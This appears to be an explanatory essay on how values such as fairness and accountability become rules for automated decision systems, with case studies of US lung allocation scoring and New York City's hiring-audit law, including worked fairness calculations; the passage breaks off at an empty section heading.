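# Writing social values into rules for AI and automated systems

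## What it means to write a social value into a rule

A social value is something a society wants its institutions to respect, such as fairness, accountability or safety. Public bodies have long had to turn these values into instructions that people can follow and inspectors can check. This work has become harder to put off with automated decision systems. These are software, with or without machine learning, whose output makes or shapes a decision about a person, such as whether she gets a loan or a job interview. A loan officer told to be fair can work out what that means for each applicant, but with software, someone must decide in advance which facts count and how heavily. Anyone who wants to check the result also needs a test to check it against.

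### Agreement on the words

There is little argument about the values themselves. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments and other bodies, nearly nine in ten of them issued after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, later reviewed 200 such documents and found at least 17 recurring principles.

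The count overstates how much the guidelines agree, though. American and British bodies had issued 34 of the 84 documents, and none came from an African or South American country acting on its own. Jobin and colleagues also grouped many terms under each heading, so a call for unbiased data and a call for a right to challenge decisions both counted as "justice and fairness". They found that the guidelines differed on how to interpret each principle, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Most of the documents in the larger review offered no practical method, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. In 2026, John P. Nelson wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *What Do We Want From AI?* that nobody opposes fairness as an ideal, but people fight over particular policies such as affirmative action.

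### What fairness and accountability can mean

One disagreement about fairness is whether it describes how someone makes a decision or the result. In the procedural sense, a lender is fair if it applies the same criteria to everyone and can give its reasons. In the substantive sense, the results must also be acceptable. For instance, they must not deepen a disadvantage that a group already suffers. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of software that fines every speeding driver alike, whether the driver is a politician or someone rushing to a sick relative in hospital.

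Software is very good at applying rules consistently, so almost any system would count as fair in the procedural sense alone. The chapter draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to explain why consistency isn't enough. "Treat like cases alike" is the constant part of fairness, but the criterion for deciding which cases are alike varies. Suppose two loan applicants have the same income and savings, but one spent three years out of work raising a child. Whether they are alike depends on what one thinks lending is for. Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data doesn't settle the question either. The chapter argues that supposedly neutral criteria of merit can still favour the majority, because people have had unequal chances to acquire merit.

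Fairness can also apply to individuals or to groups. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022) defines individual fairness as requiring similar outcomes for two people who are similar except for a protected feature such as sex. Group fairness compares averages across groups, and it is mathematically impossible to satisfy every definition of it at once. Discrimination law makes a related distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected feature. Indirect discrimination, close to what American lawyers call disparate impact, means a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group, whatever its intent. European law permits such a practice if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and judges have considerable room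 to decide which means qualify.

Accountability has an even looser meaning. Some people use it to mean giving reasons to those a decision affects, others to mean legal liability for harm, and others to mean that a wrong decision can be undone. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines rarely defined the word and named different parties as accountable, including developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". The choice of party matters because the developer builds a system and the deployer uses it to make decisions, and in lending these are often separate firms. The deployer has the applicant's file, but the developer may be the only one who knows why the score came out as it did.

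### From a value to a test

The "values hierarchy" of Ibo van de Poel, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, is one tool for turning a value into something an engineer can build. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) puts values at the top, followed by norms, which state what respecting a value means in a given context, and then design requirements. He used a henhouse as an example in a lecture, which the Delft Design for Values Institute recounts in *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018). The value is animal welfare. One norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirement is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, with 40 centimetres of height over at least 65% of the area.

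A regulator needs one more level, a measure, to find out whether anyone has met the requirement. For hens, a tape measure is enough. For most values, checking is much harder, as an invented example shows.

A legislature wants lenders to be accountable when their software refuses someone a loan. It first has to choose what accountability means, and it chooses giving reasons over liability and repair. The resulting norm is that rejected applicants should be able to learn why. The legislature then writes a requirement that the lender send a letter within 30 days naming the four factors that most lowered the applicant's score. Finally, it chooses a measure, the percentage of refusals for which lenders send the letter on time.

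Each of those steps could have been different. The norm could have been that applicants can correct wrong data about themselves. The rule could have required the letter to state what change would have got the loan approved, which is often more useful than a list of factors. And because the measure only counts letters, a lender could score 100% by sending everyone the words "insufficient credit history", even if its customers understood no more than before.

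The percentage is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a value that nobody can measure directly. A better proxy might be the share of applicants who, after reading the letter, can name one thing they could do differently, though it would cost more to collect.

*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) applies the hierarchy to AI and stresses that the steps down it are not deductions, so people can accept the value and reject the norm. A relation called "for the sake of" links the levels. The letter exists for the sake of letting applicants learn why, which matters for the sake of accountability. Reading the hierarchy upwards can therefore reveal a requirement that no longer serves its purpose. The hierarchy also helps locate a dispute. According to van de Poel, people may disagree about whether a value is relevant at all, how much it weighs against other values,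 which conception of it is best, and how to specify it for the task in hand. A bank and a consumer group may both want accountability and disagree only about the four factors.

Choosing a conception of the value is the easiest step to overlook. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need an interface for deciding who sees what, and a database that keeps track of their decisions. If it means keeping information within the setting where people find sharing it appropriate, such as with their doctor but not their employer, the designers have to build those norms into the flow of data. The Delft institute's post fairly criticizes the three-level diagram for leaving this step out. It also reports a more basic objection from the audience, that someone who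 cares about animal welfare might refuse to design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel accepted that the question matters morally and that his method doesn't cover it. The loan example also leaves out the question of whether software should be refusing people loans at all.

People acting in good faith can still lose a value when they write it into a rule. Moats, in *The Narrowing of Values*, describes fieldwork with a Finnish start-up that set out to "put principles into practice" and produced public registers of the AI systems that Helsinki and Amsterdam use. The team chose to focus on transparency because it believed this would make the other principles possible, then consulted developers, city governments and members of the public about what to disclose. By the end, transparency had come to mean self-reporting. Moats thinks some narrowing is inevitable and suggests asking how easily it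 can be reversed when outsiders complain. Commercial systems can replace values with cruder substitutes. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, points to platforms that treat clicks and watch time as evidence of what people value, although these mostly record impulse.

### The forms a rule can take

A public body that has chosen its value and its norm still has to choose what kind of rule to write. The table shows how seven kinds of rule would apply to the invented lender. In the table, human review is a second look at an automated outcome by a person with the power to change it, and a technical standard is a detailed specification written by a standards body.

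| Form | For the lender | Does well | Does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No refusals by software alone | Leaves little room for doubt | Stops good uses along with bad ones |
| Numerical limit | At most 1% of refusals may rest on wrong data | Makes checking cheap | Invites firms to aim at the number |
| Published measure | Refusal rates by sex and age, every year | Lets outsiders compare lenders | Changes little if nobody acts on it |
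| Open-ended duty | Reasonable care to treat applicants fairly | Reaches cases nobody foresaw | Leaves firms guessing until someone rules |
| Procedural right | Human review on request | Works without agreement on the right outcome | Helps only those who use it |
| Technical standard | A set method for testing scoring software | Supplies engineering detail | Gives specialists choices about values |
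| Purchasing condition | A state bank buys only software that meets listed terms | Uses the state's power as a customer | Binds only firms that want the contract |

Real laws combine these approaches. A statute can impose a duty of care, define that duty through a technical standard, and give the applicant a right of appeal if both fail.

### Precise rules against open-ended duties

The oldest argument about form concerns how much to settle in advance. A precise rule, such as a number or a ban, fixes beforehand what counts as compliance. An open-ended duty gets its meaning case by case. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, illustrate the difference with a motorway: a limit of 70 miles per hour, or an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. (Legal scholars often call the second kind a "standard", which has nothing to do with technical standards.)

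Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice in terms of cost and timing. Precise rules usually take more work to write, because their content has to be decided in advance. Open-ended duties take more work to follow and enforce, because each person has to guess what the duty demands and each judge has to work it out afterwards. People are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is. It seems to follow that precision is worth the effort when the same situation comes up thousands of times, as loan refusals do, but not when it comes up only twice. Kaplow also distinguished precision from simplicity. A rule that settles everything in advance can still run to 200 pages, and Schuett and colleagues note that firms may find a long list of technical requirements harder to follow than a plain principle.

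Precise rules are certain and cheap to enforce, but they nearly always catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, and they become outdated as the technology changes. They can also encourage firms to tick boxes or game the rules. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran software that cut emissions when it detected a test. Open-ended duties are harder to game in this way, but they lead cautious firms to do too much and bold firms too little, depending on how each rates its chances of getting caught.

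The choice of form also determines who decides what the value means. The legislature or agency decides when it writes a precise rule, but an open-ended duty leaves the first decision to the regulated firm. If the law requires only that lenders give a "reasonable explanation", the bank's own lawyers write the working definition of accountability, and it stands until a regulator or a customer challenges it. A legislature that leaves a word vague to avoid a political fight therefore lets the party with the most at stake define it first.

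For the most capable general-purpose AI systems, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and making the rules more specific over time, because the risks are poorly understood and good practice hardly exists yet. But they also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, which by their own account is a reason for either specific rules or close oversight. They choose oversight, so their case depends heavily on regulators having the staff and access to carry it out. Rules can also become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, once it was clear that the detail was burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island.

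### Who writes the rule

Legislatures pass statutes, which carry the most democratic authority and take the longest to amend. Agencies issue regulations under those statutes and usually know the industry better. Standards bodies, some of them private, write technical standards. Following these is formally voluntary, but European Union law presumes that a firm has complied if it follows a standard from an officially appointed body (a "presumption of conformity"). Courts later decide what a duty required in a particular dispute, and sometimes whether the rule was lawful.

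Each level below the statute adds detail, and much of the value's content comes from that detail. In the loan example, parliament might require lenders to explain refusals, an agency might add the 30 days and the four factors, and a standards body might specify how to calculate which factors mattered most. A court might then have to decide whether "insufficient credit history" counts as an explanation. Schuett and colleagues would assign the detail to whoever has the expertise, can update it easily and has incentives in line with the rule's purpose. These criteria may not all favor the same body. If a standards committee knows the most but consists largely of the firms it is writing for, Schuett and colleagues would leave more of the work to the regulator. Whether expertise is the right qualification for choosing among values belongs to a separate argument about whose values should count.

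The eight cases that follow show how much the form a value takes in a rule affects who chooses the value, how it becomes testable, who objects and what happens. Because they were picked for variety, they allow a comparison of where each form places the difficult choice, but not a ranking of the forms. The American system for allocating donor lungs uses published weights, and New York City's hiring law uses a ratio. For self-driving cars, Germany wrote ethical principles and Britain set a human benchmark. The European Union's AI Act passes fundamental rights to technical standards bodies, while Colorado moved from a duty to prevent discrimination to a right of appeal. The United States government has made political neutrality a contract term, and China tests generative AI against official values and sets a pass rate. Taiwan and Amsterdam asked citizens before anyone drafted the rule.

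## Lung transplants in the United States: values as published weights

In 2024, 3,710 people joined the American waiting list for donor lungs and surgeons performed 3,340 transplants, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. When lungs become available, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them. Since March 2023, it has used the composite allocation score, a number from 0 to 100. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national matching system under federal oversight, chooses the weights in the score and publishes them as policy. The values in the score are visible because it is a formula whose weights people chose and wrote down, rather than a machine learning model.

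The previous system's values were harder to see. It sorted patients into 36 classes by features such as age, blood type and distance, and ranked individuals only within a class. One boundary was 250 nautical miles from the donor, so a very sick patient at 251 miles could rank below a healthier one at 249. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, describe an attempt to work out the weights implied by the old rules. Distance accounted for 81% of the total weight, and medical urgency and expected survival together accounted for 10%. The 81% comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, but distance still had the largest weight over shorter ranges.

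### Five goals

The score has five goals, each tied to an aim in federal transplant law.

| Goal | What counts | Legal aim | Weight, March 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | Rank patients by urgency, on objective medical criteria | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | Expected days of life in the five years after a transplant | Avoid futile transplants | 25 | 23.61 |
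| Biological disadvantage | Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | Promote access to transplants | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Being under 18, or having once donated an organ | Promote access and meet children's needs | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | Distance from the donor to the patient's hospital | Place organs efficiently | 10 | 15 |

The law lists these aims without weights, and OPTN had to decide what each one meant. It interpreted "avoid futile transplants" by making expected survival after the transplant a quarter of the score, with slightly more credit for each extra day, up to five years. The phrase could have meant only that nobody should get lungs if they would die within months even with a transplant. Under federal rules, a patient's place of residence also shouldn't matter except where the other aims require it, so distance can count only because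 it affects how efficiently organs reach patients.

To calculate a score, the computer rates the patient from 0 to 1 on each factor, multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. The rating scales involve value judgements too. The scale for survival after transplant is a straight line, so someone who would live s of the 1,826 days in five years gets s/1826. The scale for urgency is a curve, (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24, where d is the number of days the patient would live in the next year without a transplant. A day therefore matters more when few are left. Miller and Alcorn explain that losing one day takes away a quarter of the access to a transplant for a patient with four days left, but only 1% for a patient with 100 days left.

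### Two patients and one weight

Ruth and Carl are invented adults who match on blood type, antibodies and height. Ruth would live 100 days of the next year without a transplant and 1,300 days of the next five years with one. Carl is less sick, and his figures are 250 and 1,500. Ruth's hospital is 700 nautical miles from the donor and Carl's is 40. The table uses the formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) and leaves out the points Ruth and Carl have in common.

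| Points for | Ruth, efficiency at 10 | Carl, efficiency at 10 | Ruth, efficiency at 15 | Carl, efficiency at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9.74 | 1.83 | 9.20 | 1.73 |
| Survival | 17.80 | 20.54 | 16.81 | 19.39 |
| Efficiency | 5.50 | 9.84 | 8.25 | 14.76 |
| **Total** | **33.04** | **32.21** | **34.26** | **35.88** |

Ruth gets the lungs if efficiency counts for 10 points. If it counts for 15 and the other weights shrink to keep the total the same, Carl gets them, even though neither patient's condition has changed. The weights determine how much of one consideration makes up for another, in this case how much extra urgency makes up for 660 nautical miles.

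The example uses the current distance scale throughout to isolate the effect of the weight. Ruth would have led by about three points under the scale in force until May 2026, which penalized long distances less.

### Comparing values in pairs

To find out what people thought the weights should be, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare two factors at a time and rate how much more one matters, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). Six factors make 15 pairs. Suppose someone thinks urgency matters twice as much as survival and six times as much as efficiency, and survival matters three times as much as efficiency. Those answers fit the ratio 6:3:1, which gives weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method arranges them in a grid and uses the grid's principal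 eigenvector, scaled to add up to 100%, as a compromise.

*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part in the exercise, spending an average of eight minutes on it. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of participants, and patients, including recipients and their families, made up 31%. Alcorn warned OPTN's lung committee, which was drafting the score, that the exercise was not a public opinion survey. It was also not a citizens' assembly, where people chosen by lot hear evidence before they decide.

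Of the six groups, only hospital staff put urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, ranked people who had once donated an organ first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Alcorn reported one set of results that counted all the groups equally. This stopped hospital staff from dominating, but it gave small groups as much say as the group of about 60 patients. No method of combining rankings meets every reasonable condition.

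When the groups were counted equally, priority for children received 22% of the weight, survival 19%, urgency and biological disadvantage 18% each, past donors 11% and efficiency 10%. The adopted weights followed these results loosely. Efficiency stayed at 10 and children got 20, but urgency and survival rose to 25 each, while biological disadvantage fell to 15 and past donors to 5. The exercise probably most influenced the balance between urgency and survival. The old lung score had weighted urgency twice as heavily as survival, every group wanted survival to count for more, and the committee made the two equal.

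Miller and Alcorn report simulations with efficiency weighted at 10%, which predicted 260 deaths on the waiting list under equal weights, 231 under the old two-to-one balance and 435 under the rules then in force. Deaths within two years of a transplant hardly differed between equal weights and the two-to-one balance, at 23.4% and 23.7% respectively. The committee therefore accepted 29 more simulated deaths on the waiting list for little benefit at two years, though these figures wouldn't show a gain at five years.

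### Counting years of life

*Voices in the Code* (David Robinson, 2022) describes an earlier plan for kidneys that put far more weight on survival. In the 2000s OPTN's kidney committee proposed ranking patients largely by life-years gained, meaning how much longer each would live with a new kidney than without one. Younger people usually gain more years, so many kidneys would have gone to them instead of older patients. Older patients objected at public hearings, the plan raised questions under age discrimination law, and OPTN dropped it. The system introduced instead, in December 2014, uses predicted survival mainly for the best fifth of kidneys, which go first to the fifth of patients with the longest predicted survival.

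Britain's liver score, in use since 2018, drew the opposite complaint. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that it disadvantages younger patients. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one, but only over the next five years. A 30-year-old might gain 40 years from a new liver, but the score counts at most five of them. Older patients are more likely to die soon without a transplant, so they tend to gain more within that period.

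The lung committee also replaced its one-year horizon with a five-year one, partly because people who took part in the comparisons had said that one year was too short. This choice affects who gets lungs, as the weights do, although it looks like a technical detail. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct a lung transplant programme in Tampa, wrote that counting long-term survival so heavily puts older people with scarred lungs at a disadvantage, even though they still benefit from a transplant.

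### Results and the blood type correction

In the score's first year, the transplant rate rose by 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*. The rate at which patients died or became too sick for surgery fell by 29%, from 24 to 17. These are before-and-after comparisons, so the score may not account for all of the change. The simulations had predicted a lower transplant rate, which suggests that something else, perhaps a larger supply of donors, also helped.

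The simulations also did not predict a serious problem. OPTN (2023) found that in the first six months, transplants to patients with blood type O fell from 646 to 601, while transplants to patients of every other type rose. Type O patients can accept only type O lungs, which patients of any other type can also accept. The old classes put patients with the donor's exact blood type first. The new score removed that priority and gave too few points for type O to make up for it.

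OPTN corrected this on 27 September 2023, according to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients. After the change, type O patients got all 5 available points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. The fault was in the rating scale, so blood type's weight stayed at 5%, and the problem and its correction could not be seen from the published weights alone.

The correction didn't close the gap. In October 2025 the lung committee planned a further change, after simulations suggested that more weight on blood type could narrow the gap without adding deaths or travel (OPTN, 2025). The board told the committee to deal with efficiency first.

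### The fight over five points

The board was responding to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN. HRSA had found that procurement organisations were increasingly skipping patients on the ranked list, and that the rise coincided with the new score. About 15% of lungs went to patients out of sequence in 2024. HRSA said this was because wider sharing had put patients at too many distant hospitals near the top of each list. Every hospital gets time to answer an offer, and one committee member estimated that going through the top 20 patients could take at least 11 hours.

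Putting more weight on distance would shorten the process a little. In simulations, a weight of 15% and a steeper distance scale cut the median trip by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the number of hospitals represented among the first 25 patients from 16 to 14. Predicted deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, though within the margin of error. Children and the shortest patients, who are disproportionately women, could lose some access.

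Skipping had already been falling for months without any change to the score, and on 17 November 2025 twelve committee members voted to leave the weights alone and keep monitoring (OPTN, 2025). Asked for a fallback in case the board insisted on a change, nine chose the 15% option and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted the fallback by 30 votes to 2, as an emergency action without prior public comment. The summary of the board meeting describes skipping as close to its level before the 2023 reform (OPTN, 2025). The emergency rule did not take effect until May 2026, and it lapses after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent.

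Patients and doctors objected loudly once the comment period opened. ISHLT (2026), the international society for heart and lung transplant professionals, strongly opposed the change. It argued that OPTN had neither shown that the old weights caused the skipping nor finished the modelling the committee had asked for. It also disputed that there was an emergency, and the six-month wait between the vote and the start date does make one hard to believe. HRSA's representative had given the committee another reason to act, that passing over patients for organs was exposing the system to legal claims. That is a reason to stop the skipping, but it doesn't show that changing the weights would stop it.

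The dispute has also delayed a composite score for kidneys, which OPTN had been developing on the lung model. HRSA ordered a pause in 2025 until the skipping had been dealt with. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that in January 2026 officials were still reviewing the first draft remedies, including a faster route for kidneys that are hard to place. The board had discussed restarting work on other organs when it voted on the lung weights, and ISHLT suspects this influenced the vote.

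### Do visible weights make a rule legitimate?

Publishing the weights clearly improved the debate, because commenters could make more specific proposals than anyone could have made about the 36 classes. Neeraj Sinha, another commenter on the new policy, pointed out that points for blood type O had fallen from 5 to 4.72, less than three years after OPTN had raised them because they were too low. Sinha wrote that if efficiency had to have five more points, they should all come from the 20 for children, because 15 would still put a child ahead of any adult. Other commenters can check the arithmetic even if they disagree with the proposal.

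However, the weights rank only the patients whom doctors have referred and hospitals have listed, and procurement organisations can skip patients in the ranking. HRSA told the committee that skipping had affected about 90% of waiting patients.

Being able to see a rule's effects also doesn't give anyone a say in it. Older kidney patients saw what they would lose under the life-years plan while it was still a proposal, and they helped to stop it. Lung patients could see just as precisely what they stood to lose, but OPTN asked for their views only after the board had voted.

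## New York City's hiring law: fairness as a published ratio

OPTN publishes the weights that go into its lung score. New York City instead lets employers use any factors and weights they like in software that screens job applicants, but requires them to publish every year how often the software favoured applicants of each sex and race. The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023, after writing a detailed rule. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

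### Tools, audits and notices

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or make recommendations about candidates for a job or promotion. To be covered, the software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

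Two firms can therefore use the same software and have different duties. The law applies to a firm that gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and references, but not to one that gives the score 40% and the interview 60%. Software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply is also exempt, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), because the people it finds or invites haven't yet applied for a specific job.

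An employer that uses a covered tool must have had it audited within the past year by an independent auditor, someone who did not help build or use the tool and has no financial stake in it. DCWP does not approve or license auditors. The employer must post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The statute lets candidates request an alternative selection process, but under DCWP's rule employers don't have to provide one.

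These duties fall on the employer that deploys the tool. The developer can commission an audit for its customers to share, but the employer is liable if there isn't one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. They also note that most employers lease their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't see the model's workings or training data. The city could require an audit of outcomes much more easily than an audit of the software.

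### Calculating the ratio

The statute requires the audit to test for disparate impact, but it doesn't define a measure. DCWP chose the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply for a job, and the software passes 40 of the men and 24 of the women to the interview stage. The selection rates are 40/100 = 0.40 for men and 24/80 = 0.30 for women. Men have the highest rate, so their impact ratio is 1, and the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

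Some tools give every applicant a score and leave the employer to decide whom to interview. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it (the "scoring rate"). A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In DCWP's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

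Auditors have to calculate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which can reveal much larger gaps. In the culture fit example, 75% of Hispanic men score above the median but only 25% of Asian women do, a ratio of 0.33. However, the sample includes only 12 Asian women, and some other groups have four people, so one person's score can shift the rate for one of those smaller groups by 25 percentage points.

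A ratio based on the median can miss a gap among the top scorers. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women and puts 50 of each above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate.

Employers can also rely on an audit that pools data from many users of the same tool, as long as they contributed their own data or have never used the tool before. Suppose the employer whose tool passed 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women pools its data with firms where the tool passed 160 of 400 men and 128 of 320 women. The pooled selection rates are 40% and 38%, so the employer can post a ratio of 0.95 even though its own is 0.75. DCWP doesn't require the firms to have used the tool for the same type of job.

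The audit also leaves some people out. It doesn't cover age or disability, although the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that rejected all older applicants. The audit reports only the total number of applicants who don't state their sex or race, because DCWP forbids auditors to infer either. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, auditors may exclude it from the ratios, though they must still publish its size and selection rate. In DCWP's other worked example, a résumé screener, the only ratio below 0.8 is for a group of 17 Native American women, which is small enough to exclude.

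### The four-fifths guideline

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. It would have been 0.81 if the software had either passed two more women or rejected three more men. An employer can therefore reach the threshold by rejecting more men, without improving any woman's chances.

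The guidelines never made four-fifths a strict limit. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. With 180 applicants, a gap at least as large as the one in the example would arise by chance about one time in six, even if the tool favoured neither sex. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the ratio would still be 0.75.

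New York adopted the calculation without the threshold. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.75, or 0.33, complies with Local Law 144 once it publishes the number and notifies candidates. DCWP says the law requires no specific action based on the results. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The law was meant to reduce bias in hiring tools by making employers publish audit results. As Wright and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would want fairer ones. This depends on the published numbers being good enough to compare. In January 2023, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objected in comments to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) that the law defined the impact ratio but not the procedures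 that would make an audit adequate.

### Three measures of fairness

The impact ratio compares selection rates, but there are other ways to compare how a tool treats two groups. Three of the most common are:

- Equal selection rates: the tool passes the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the tool rejects the same share of each group's qualified applicants (the false negative rate, or FNR) and passes the same share of its unqualified applicants (the false positive rate, or FPR).
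- Equal predictive value: of the applicants who pass, the same share in each group is qualified (the positive predictive value, or PPV).

Each measure fits a different view of what fairness requires. One reason to prefer equal selection rates is the belief that groups differ in measured qualifications mainly because they had unequal chances to acquire them. Equal error rates suit the view that equally qualified people deserve the same chance of passing, whatever their group. Equal predictive value means that applicants who pass are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group.

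A public argument about these measures began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than their white counterparts to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why both claims could be true.

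Her argument needs only a little algebra. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified. As a fraction of the whole group, the qualified people who pass are p(1 − FNR) and the unqualified people who pass are (1 − p)FPR. PPV is the qualified share of everyone who passes, so the ratio of unqualified to qualified passes is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

(1 − p)FPR / [p(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and solving for FPR gives

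FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a hiring tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 for two groups. Its false positive rate (FPR) for each group is p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the share of the group that is qualified. The last two terms multiply to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for both groups. If half of group A is qualified, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the group's FPR is 20%. If a quarter of group B is qualified, p/(1 − p) is one third and the group's FPR is 6.7%. The tool cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR for both groups unless their qualified shares are equal or it never passes an unqualified person.

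The table shows the choices for 600 applicants from each group. Group A's results stay the same, and the three columns for group B show what happens when the employer pursues each measure. The last column assumes the best case, in which every qualified applicant in group B passes.

| | Group A | B, equal predictive value | B, equal error rates | B, equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
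| Applicants who pass | 300 | 150 | 210 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 240 | 120 | 120 | 150 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% | 57% | 50% |
| **Impact ratio for B** | – | **0.50** | **0.70** | **1.00** |

A tool that is equally predictive for both groups gets an impact ratio of 0.50, and a tool with equal error rates gets 0.70. Both would look discriminatory under the four-fifths guideline. Only a tool whose mistakes favor group B would look perfectly fair, so by using the impact ratio, DCWP also chose a conception of fairness.

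Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability in every group, people who turn out to be qualified should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who turn out to be unqualified. A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the prediction is perfect. It can come close to meeting all three only if the groups' shares are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

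### Choosing a measure by context

The proofs rule out a law that requires every kind of equality at once, but a legislature can still pick the measure that fits the decision. In a bail hearing, a false positive may jail someone who would not have reoffended, so the case for equal false positive rates is strong. In hiring, a false positive gives an unqualified person an interview. A false negative harms applicants more, because a qualified person loses the chance of a job. A hiring law could therefore require equal false negative rates, and the tool with an impact ratio of 0.50 would pass.

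The law can also use different measures at different stages. In an American disparate impact case, the inquiry starts with a gap in selection rates. The employer can then defend its screening method by showing that it is related to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), describes the central question as whether a screening device measures what the job requires, although the Trump administration is attacking this part of the law. A low ratio raises that question, and evidence about predictive value can help to answer it, but New York's audit supplies only the ratio.

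Selection rates are practical because they require only a count of who applied and who passed. Nobody knows what share of each group is truly qualified, because employers never see how the people they rejected would have performed. Employers could use the performance ratings of people they hired, but managers' ratings can be biased too. The disadvantage of selection rates is that a ratio of 0.50 could come from a tool that measures a real difference in skill or from one that marks people down for attending a women's college.

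### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

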